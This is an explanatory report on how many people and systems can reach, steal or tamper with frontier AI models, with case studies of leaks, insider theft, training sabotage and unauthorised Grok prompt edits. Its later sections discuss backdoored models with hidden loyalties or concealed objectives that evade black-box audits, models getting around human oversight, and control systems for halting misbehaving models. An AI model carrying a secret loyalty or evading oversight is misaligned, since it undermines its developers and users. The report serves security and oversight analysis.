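Hackers have stolen weights that a company had not shared with anyone. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making images, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories. The stolen files, which soon circulated online, included its image models. NovelAI was far from a frontier developer, and its image models were adapted from one that was already public. But the thief did not need to work there, so even an exact count of authorised staff would not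 have included everyone who could reach the models.

The public learned of all three leaks because copies appeared online. A competitor or intelligence service that obtained a model would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. The evidence in his case has been tested more thoroughly than in the other thefts by employees, because his case went to a jury.

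A grand jury first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a trial jury convicted him of all 14. He was the first person convicted of economic espionage in a case about AI, according to Toner.

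The stolen files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A competitor could use the files to build better data centres, but they contained no model, and none of the charges concerned weights.

Ding worked on the software for these data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential information about them, so he did not have to break into anything. At trial, his lawyer argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them, Courthouse News reported. A defence lawyer has a motive to choose a large number. Ding's conviction doesn't show that the number was wrong, because the jury could have believed it and still decided that Google had taken reasonable care to protect the files. If the lawyer was right, many people could have done what Ding did, but that doesn't show how many could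 open the weights of Google's models.

By the prosecutors' account, Ding began copying files in May 2022, but Google did not notice him moving any of them outside its network until December 2023. He assured an investigator that he had kept nothing. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a new AI company. It then searched its older records, which had held evidence of the theft for more than a year, and found the earlier copying.

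### Engineers who changed employers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had helped develop and train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company accused him of copying confidential files shortly before he resigned that July, and said that he had admitted taking them when it confronted him. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

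Someone who trains a company's main model is more likely than most employees to have access to its weights. But Reuters described the disputed material as information about AI technology that xAI considered better than ChatGPT's, and did not mention weights. If Li did take the files, he may have lacked permission to open the weights, or he may have had permission and not wanted them. OpenAI has its own models and could hardly have used a copy of Grok openly, while an engineer who knows how a competitor solved a hard problem can be useful immediately.

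xAI said it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs about two weeks after he resigned. That was much faster than Google in Ding's case, though still long enough for someone to pass the files on.

OpenAI made a similar accusation of its own in a filing of 14 October 2026. It alleged that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, his previous employer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). The files concerned an unreleased device and included images, engineering data and supplier information. OpenAI also claimed that he later gave Apple's senior leaders a presentation about the product, according to KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*. Apple replied that it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI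 information, and the court has not ruled on either account.

The man had worked at OpenAI for six months, so a fairly new employee may have had access to detailed plans for a secret product. OpenAI says some of the transfers took place on his last day, 2 June. It says it learned of them through a recent investigation that arose from Apple's lawsuit against it, so without the lawsuit it might never have looked.

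### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen. They accused him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by the company's executives. He faces one charge under a federal wiretapping law.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. He had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team until the company fired him on the day of his arrest.

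The accused engineer had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). These meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, according to an FBI agent's affidavit reported in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). If the accusation is true, the engineer could hear conversations that OpenAI had authorised only a small group to hear, because he worked in the same building.

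Alfozan also had an AI tool, which the affidavit calls a "productivity agent", that could answer questions about the company. Gioino writes that about six weeks before the events in late September, Alfozan asked it which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. He also asked about building addresses and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

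Many employees could probably have asked the same questions, and most would have had innocent reasons, such as booking a room for a visitor. Each answer on its own may not have been secret. But an employee who once had to ask several colleagues, any of whom might have wondered why, can now ask a machine all of the questions. Such tools may let employees find out more even if the company doesn't change anyone's permissions. Reuters's sources had raised a similar concern about AI agents that can search OpenAI's shared code.

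OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. The company then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say the camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October looking at the place where the recorder had been. The same day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag that also contained his wallet and identity card.

It is still unclear what he obtained, if anything. OpenAI could not recover any files from the first recorder's memory card, so nobody has shown that it captured a conversation. But prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The recorder that OpenAI found was not installed until late September,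 so some of the recordings may come from another device, or from meetings he was entitled to attend. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

Alfozan's lawyer replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. A judge granted him release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. They were due to argue this on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release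 of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January 2027.

OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported in October. This is plausible, since a microphone can't copy a model and the company can check its logs for requests to open the weights. But it doesn't show whether Alfozan's job would have allowed him to request them. His alleged choice of a recorder doesn't prove that he couldn't reach the weights either, because someone who wanted to know OpenAI's plans or its negotiations with governments would not find that information in the weights.

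### Intruders who reached internal systems

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' internal systems, apparently without reaching any weights. The hacker who entered OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 needed only an ordinary employee's access to it. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that the hacker extracted "algorithmic secrets", or methods for building models. This sounds more serious than ITPro's earlier report that the hacker did not seem to have obtained algorithms.

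Both accounts could be accurate, because staff may have described a method on the forum without posting the code for it. Toner was on the board that OpenAI informed of the intrusion, so she may know more than the press did. But in her written testimony she cites a 2024 New York Times article for this point, and she does not claim to add anything from her time on the board.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said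 Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards.

Employees in finance or sales may work every day in the systems that Cathedral entered without having access to any model. Getting into one of an AI company's systems doesn't necessarily give someone access to the others. The intrusion is modest evidence that Anthropic separates its business systems from its weights. The evidence would be stronger if Cathedral had tried to reach the weights from the business systems and failed.

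The division would have to be just as good at companies that hold part of a developer's secrets. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Much of it could probably help to train advanced models. The weights of a leading model are about as large, so the theft shows that size alone does not protect them.

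| Case | What someone took or reached | Access the person legitimately had | Others with the same access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown; Meta had shared copies with researchers | Not public | A copy appeared online |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights | Customer's early access | Not public | A copy appeared online |
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on chips and data centres | Engineer's permission to read them | Thousands, according to the defence | Google noticed later transfers |
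| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential technical files | Engineer who helped train Grok | Not public | Review of security logs |
| OpenAI and Apple, 2026 (alleged) | Over 100 files on a device | Employee for six months | Not public | Investigation during a lawsuit |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Meetings, possibly | None to the room | Executives and assistants could reserve it | Staff found the recorder |
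| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of technology | None | Staff who used the forum | Not public |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and messages | None | Not public | The researchers announced it |

### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

The lack of known thefts of leading models by employees doesn't show that few employees could steal one. No theft of GPT-4 has become public, although hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen it if William Saunders's testimony is right.

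Few employees with access may try to steal a model. Engineers at these companies earn a great deal, often in shares that would lose value if a competitor obtained the company's best model, and they would risk prison. A stolen model is also hard to sell, because the buyer needs expensive machines to run it and can't advertise where it came from, and a better model may appear within months. An engineer can profit from what she knows more safely by changing jobs, and much of that knowledge may be legal to use.

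Some thefts may also go undetected. Google took about 19 months to notice Ding, and OpenAI apparently found the files it accuses its former employee of taking only through a lawsuit. Someone who copied weights for an intelligence service would probably be more careful than either man. A company that discovered such a theft might keep it secret, as OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. California's reporting rule would usually allow this.

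A rough calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose that *n* people at all the leading developers can copy weights, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, and that 30 per cent of thefts become public. Over three years, the expected number of publicly known thefts is

*n* × 3 × 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00009*n*,

and the chance of hearing about none is roughly e raised to the power of −0.00009*n*.

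| People who can copy weights, across all developers | Chance of no publicly known theft in three years |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 41% |

Someone who at first considered 100 and 1,000 people equally likely should, after three years with no known theft, put the odds at only about 52 to 48 in favour of 100. The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence against very large numbers, since the odds of 100 against 10,000 would move to about 71 to 29. The rates used here are guesses. If employees were ten times as likely to steal, the odds of 100 against 1,000 would shift to about 69 to 31, which is still far from conclusive.

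The absence of a public leak is somewhat better evidence about angry or idealistic employees who want everyone to have a model, because they would probably post it online and users would quickly recognise it, as they did with Miqu. No employee seems to have done this with a leading closed model, even though one person with a full copy would be enough. Either people with that motive are rare among those with access, or the companies' controls have stopped them.

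The companies' security teams could tell these explanations apart, because they know how many attempts they have blocked and how many employees they have dismissed for misusing access. A company that had stopped five attempts in a year would have good reason to reduce the number of people with access, even if no theft had become public.

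## Who can run training jobs or change a deployed model?

An employee can damage a model without copying its weights. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with a colleague's training jobs. In 2025, xAI twice blamed unauthorised changes to its chatbot's instructions for biased answers.

Many more people can probably influence training than can copy the weights, because training uses code and data from many teams. Perhaps very few people can change a live product on their own.

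### From an idea to users

Suppose a researcher at the invented company Northmere wants to make its model better at reading contracts. She writes a program that turns public contracts into practice questions, and a colleague reviews the code before it joins the company's shared training code. She tries the idea on a small model first. When that works, her team adds the questions to the next large training job, which produces a new checkpoint. Testers examine the checkpoint, Northmere's staff use it for a few weeks, and senior managers decide whether to release it. If they approve it, engineers move it to the servers that answer customers, usually starting with a small share of them.

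Companies arrange these steps differently, but a typical division of responsibility looks like this:

| Step | Who normally approves it | Who might notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Changing training code or data | Another engineer, often from the team responsible for that code | Anyone who later works on the same files |
| Running a large training job | The managers who allocate computing power | Colleagues who watch the results |
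| Testing the new checkpoint | The heads of the testing and safety teams | Testers, including outside ones |
| Letting staff use it | Research, security and safety managers | Everyone who uses it at work |
| Releasing it | Senior leadership | Customers and independent researchers |
| Editing the system prompt or filters | A second engineer | Customers, if the effect is obvious |

Companies have published more about later steps, such as approving a model, than about earlier ones. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a new model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Only a few people have this authority, but they rely on test results and summaries and can't inspect every file that went into the model, so they may approve it without knowing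 about a change someone made months earlier.

When staff use a model before its release, many more people have a chance to notice unusual behaviour. This period lasted about six months for GPT-4, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. A shorter period leaves staff less time to find problems, and some unusual behaviour may appear only in situations that nobody tries.

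An engineer can edit the system prompt in minutes and skip most of these steps. The company may still test the edit, but it is often under pressure to act quickly, for example when a chatbot has started to insult customers.

### Changing a model without copying it

A training job usually runs under its own account. The engineer submits the code and settings, and the computing cluster loads the weights, adjusts them and saves the result in storage that the engineer may not have permission to open. In that case, she can change the model but can't download it. Her code still runs on the same machines as the weights, so this separation works only if the company also restricts what a job can send out. For this reason, RAND counts the ability to run any code on the weights as access and limits it to 100 people.

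People who supply code or data have even less access to the weights. At Northmere, 400 people can change what goes into training, while 150 have permission to read the weights or may request it. At least 250 people can therefore influence the model but may neither read its weights nor request permission to.

The main protections against theft do little about people who can run training jobs or change a deployed model. A limit on outgoing data slows down someone removing terabytes, but a harmful change to training is sent into the system and may be only a few lines long. Two-party control of the weights applies when someone asks to open them, so it doesn't cover an engineer who edits a data filter.

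Unlike theft, tampering has to leave a change in the code, the data or the model to have any effect, and colleagues can find that change later. If the company notices it, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas it can't recover a stolen copy of a model.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu was an intern in ByteDance's commercial technology group from 2021 until the company dismissed him in August 2024. In November 2024, ByteDance told all its staff that he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs in June and July. It said he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

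Social media posts had described a much bigger attack, on a cluster of more than 8,000 specialised chips, with losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such figures seriously exaggerated. It also said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, the South China Morning Post reported.

ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), an unusually large sum to demand from an intern (Insurance Journal, 2024), and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). A Beijing court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a Bloomberg report that Ifeng relayed in October 2026. The court rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October.

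Tian said on a podcast that month that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, because that intern had been stopping other people's programs and managers had not intervened. He denied carrying out a sustained attack, Yang (2026) reported for the technology site DoNews.

Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him. They said the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024, and five of them signed the statement by name, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). They said the sabotage began with an intern-led project that used fewer than 100 chips, then spread to Goku, a much larger effort to build a video-generating model.

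The length of the attack affects how much the case reveals about ByteDance's supervision. If it lasted ten days, the team found the cause fairly quickly, but if it lasted nearly five months, an intern interfered with an important project while many people were looking for the fault. ByteDance says it lasted two months. The colleagues have first-hand knowledge and risk their reputations by signing, but they are also angry with the intern.

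Ifeng also reported the colleagues' account of how they found Tian. Training had failed intermittently for months, and they could not tell whether the machines, data, settings or code were to blame. They say Tian had attended meetings about the failures. On 30 July, a team member happened to find altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. The team used the records to identify him within a day of finding the altered code, but apparently nobody had a reason to check them earlier.

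Both sides' accounts imply that an intern could interfere with work that was not his. If Tian is right about the other intern, at least two could. Huxiu reported that interns led many of the group's projects. Broad permissions for interns may therefore have been normal. Everyone who shared the machines may have been able to interfere in the same way, but nobody has published how many people shared them.

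The case doesn't show that an intern could have changed a ByteDance product. Breaking a training job to waste a colleague's time is also much easier than giving a model a particular behavior, because the latter requires producing a working model and getting it through testing.

The colleagues also said that a model Tian had set up for the team to try was a public model from elsewhere, not the one he was supposed to be training. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to this accusation when Ifeng published its report. If the accusation is true, the testers were judging the wrong model without knowing it. A company can prevent this by checking automatically that the weights under test are the ones a recorded training job produced, and that customers get the same weights.

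### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and hadn't asked anyone at the company to confirm it. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change.

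The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its existing code review for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI called the edit unauthorised, as it had the change in February.

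xAI did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin pointed out. It began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could read them and comment on changes. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

If Babuschkin's account is accurate, in February at least one fairly new xAI employee could change what Grok told users without anyone's approval. xAI is unlikely to have given this access to only one employee, so several colleagues could probably have done the same. By May, the company had a review process, at least on paper. It may have permitted no one to make such changes alone by then, but at least one person still could.

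The number in May is hard to narrow down further because xAI did not explain how the person avoided the review. The person may have used an emergency permission, which only six people have at Northmere. Or the review may have been a custom that anyone with code access could ignore, in which case the number could have been in the hundreds.

Publishing the prompts was a useful response, though it reveals a change only after the change has gone live, and only if the published version matches the one in use. Publishing weights would not provide the same check, because nobody can spot a biased opinion by reading billions of numbers the way any English reader can spot a prompt's instruction to ignore certain sources.

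The two cases suggest that detection depends more on how visible a change is than on how large the team is. The public noticed Grok's odd answers almost at once, and xAI explained them the next day. ByteDance's engineers, by their own account, spent months on failures that looked like ordinary faults.

### Controls on code, training and release

Anthropic's 2025 rules on code address several of these weaknesses by requiring signed changes, named owners for critical parts and extra reviews of some changes. Only the holder of a particular digital key can produce a given signature, so it shows whose key approved a change and whether anyone has altered the code since. With named owners, a change to an important file goes to a team that knows what the file should do, rather than to a random colleague who might approve it out of politeness.

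Anthropic's software build system also checks signatures, which should keep code from unknown sources out of the finished programs. A similar check on a training cluster would probably have blocked the files that, according to the ByteDance team, someone altered directly on one machine. But a signature only identifies who made a change. An employee with a valid key can still sign a harmful one, and the company then depends on the reviewer to catch it.

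These rules apply to code connected with weights and security systems, so different rules may apply to training data and system prompts. Claude helps with routine reviews, which gives human reviewers more time for important changes but means fewer people see the small ones.

OpenAI described a different kind of control in November 2026: a required review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. The review can catch a dangerous model, whoever made it dangerous. It would not necessarily reveal that one engineer had added something to the training data, because reviewers examine the model and the arguments for its safety. California's SB 53 also calls for developers to review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively themselves.

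OpenAI's legal duties apply mainly at the end of this path. Under its governance framework, OpenAI formally assesses severe risks from models it has released and, in some cases, from models that only its staff use. For those internal models, the assessment covers the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The documents would ideally amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on the framework when the paper was published.

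The company has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts that models make during training. It can halt this output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. Halting the output would interrupt reinforcement learning, which needs new attempts. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't depend on a model's output, so it may need other controls.

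OpenAI built Control Room mainly to contain models that misbehave, but its central list of jobs also makes it harder for an employee to run a job in secret. The list helps only if someone investigates unexplained entries, and halting a job is too late if the altered model is already in use. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs when outside testers began to examine it. OpenAI has since worked to close that gap.

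### Could a small group give a model a hidden loyalty?

So far, the known cases have caused wasted work and embarrassing answers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could do far more harm by giving a powerful model a secret loyalty to one person or group.

People who want to seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over much of this work, a leader needs less cooperation from people, and it matters a great deal whom the systems obey. A government or army might adopt a model without knowing that it has a hidden loyalty. If the developer also uses the model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them, and later employees might spread it without knowing it exists.

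To change a deployed model secretly, a group would need to influence training, either through the code and data or by running a job, and get the altered model released to users. It would not need to copy the weights. Editing the system prompt would be a poor substitute, since many employees can read it and users often manage to extract it. One engineer might be able to make the change alone at a company where the same person prepares data, starts jobs and chooses which checkpoint to release. At a company that divides these tasks, the group would need accomplices or careless colleagues.

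Colleagues would have several chances to notice. A reviewer might ask what a new set of examples is for, or a manager might see a job that no project explains. Testers might find a strange answer, and staff might come across one during the weeks of internal use. A simple calculation shows why it matters who controls each step. Suppose that there are four such checks and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the change. The chance that it gets past all four is

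0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

If each of four independent checks has a 30 per cent chance of catching a problem, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. If the people responsible for the problem carry out two of the checks themselves, only the other two can catch it, and the chance of missing it rises to 0.7² = 0.49. The 30 per cent is a guess, and real checks are not independent, because testers who trust the training team may all overlook the same thing.

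Researchers disagree about who the most likely culprits are. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry particularly about the leaders of companies and governments. A chief executive may not have permission to change the training code but can tell others to do so, assign the work to a few loyal employees and dismiss anyone who objects. A list of permissions would not include this power. Banerjee and Aarne point to the hands-on access of junior staff. An engineer acting alone has more technical opportunity than a chief executive but has to hide the change from managers and colleagues.

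It is also unclear whether tests would find a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also found that questioning can miss a loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances. Researchers altered these models on purpose, so the experiments don't show how likely a real attempt is, but they suggest that even good auditors need access to more than a model's answers.

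This conflicts with the advice to reduce the number of people who can open the weights. Every auditor with full access is another person who could steal the model. But if a company limits a project to ten people, only those ten might ask why the training data has changed, and all of them may report to the manager who changed it. A company could partly avoid this conflict by letting a few auditors from outside the project inspect the weights and training records but not alter them, with the same limits on outgoing data as everyone else.

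## Who outside the staff shares this access, and do AI agents?

A count of a developer's employees leaves out cloud companies, contractors and outside evaluators, who all have some access to frontier models. Most of them can only use a model, but some cloud staff maintain the machines that hold its weights, and a few evaluators may work with the weights themselves. The count also leaves out AI agents that work with employees' permissions.

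### Cloud staff who can reach the machines

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Machines there must hold the weights in memory to answer customers. Technicians who replace faulty parts can touch these machines, and administrators who maintain the software may be able to log in. Neither group normally has permission to open the weights, so a list of people with authorised access would omit both. Whether they have effective access depends on how well the machines' contents are protected from them.

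In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that if a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered a theft, the team carrying it out would have almost unlimited access to machines running Claude and could probably get the weights. He thought this unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

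Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the policy excluded this threat. The policy did not cover insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights, and Karnofsky thought "insiders" could include people at partner companies. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support him. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, as had everyone he asked.

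Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he consulted had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and he thought most people who met the definition were inside Anthropic. Habryka was guessing from outside the company and Karnofsky gave no total, so their exchange doesn't establish how many people have access.

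They were also partly talking about different people. Habryka meant everyone who could reach the machines, physically or through an account, while Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he didn't know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He considered partner staff who could reach the machines without authorisation to be in scope, so Anthropic's protections should stop them.

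After that, they mainly disagreed about whether those people could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult but wasn't confident. His impression was that Anthropic met its standard, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still thought Anthropic probably fell short. He estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, said that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment but would not discuss particular partners.

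Habryka was surprised that anyone at a cloud company might have authorised access. Karnofsky ruled out only that thousands have it, so the number could be anywhere from zero to several hundred. This number matters less for Google's own models, because Google trains and stores them on its own infrastructure and a count of its staff would already include its data-centre employees.

### What encrypted processing would change

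Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a machine ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with enough control over the machine might then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor work on the decrypted weights inside a protected area. Anyone who inspects the machine from outside that area should see only encrypted data.

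Before sending the key that unlocks the weights, the developer also needs to know what software the machine is running. The processor produces a signed record of that software, and the developer's key server compares the record with a list of approved programs. If a cloud administrator has altered the software, the record won't match and the server won't send the key.

If encrypted processing worked perfectly, cloud staff could still switch a machine off, but they couldn't read the weights on it. Access to the weights would depend on the people who approve the software and control the keys, most of whom probably work for the developer. The group able to read the weights would therefore be closer to the group authorised to read them. Encrypted processing would do little to restrict an engineer whom the developer had authorised to open the weights, and it would require trust in the processor's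 manufacturer.

Cloud companies already use some of these protections. Amazon says that none of its staff, however senior, can access customers' data on its Nitro servers. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what fully confidential processing would require, and inferred that the data centres Anthropic used didn't yet meet those requirements. His inference is plausible, but the paper describes a goal, so it is weak evidence of what any particular data centre lacks.

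### Contractors who use the models

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reported that roughly 50,000 people on the company's feedback platforms used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They had about 133 million exchanges with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside suppliers had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many suppliers could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people who wanted to build such a weapon.

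These contractors used the models through an interface and could not copy the weights, so adding 50,000 to an estimate of how many people can reach Anthropic's weights would be a serious mistake.

The same setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. The company later had a model search the saved conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other people deliberately testing the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice that a large group had more access than it intended, and it concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely.

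In April 2026, Anthropic also confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors did not reach weights or customer data.

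Anthropic could end the contractors' access by cancelling a key, but that would not stop someone from using a stolen copy of the weights. People can still do harm without having the weights, since a person who wants dangerous instructions needs only the model's answers.

Contractors also have some influence on training through their ratings and examples. One careless or malicious person among 50,000 would probably have little effect, but a group that agreed to reward the same unusual behaviour might have more, unless the company compared their ratings with other people's.

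### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Developers used to limit most outside evaluators to querying a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this black-box access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Grey-box access also lets an evaluator see some of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access adds the weights, training data and development documents. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts.

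In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This arrangement went further than most earlier ones. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This description does not specify whether they can open the weights, because a member of a risk team might need only to run models and read internal documents.

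Sam Altman had already pledged in September, in response to an earlier promise by Anthropic, that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access too. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four organisations, and some of their terms are public:

| Team | Size, length or scope | What it may use | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
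| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records | No published results on models that only staff use |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, at first | Samples from checkpoints, and training and monitoring records | The agreed run and resources |
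| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let the assessors get access to "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" if their work requires it. A checkpoint contains weights, but an assessor can query it without being able to copy it. METR's work involves sampling checkpoints, which normally means collecting their answers. Goodfire's researchers study how models work internally, so they are probably the most likely of the four groups to need the weights, though they too might use tools that prevent copying.

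Critics thought these terms were too narrow. Many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the evaluators' access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

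Narrow terms of access reduce the risk of theft. Hurel and her co-authors recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. They list stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among the dangers. The extra risk from evaluators is probably modest at present, since the two teams with a published size have six members each, while hundreds of employees may work on a frontier model. A good evaluator could also reduce the overall risk, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights.

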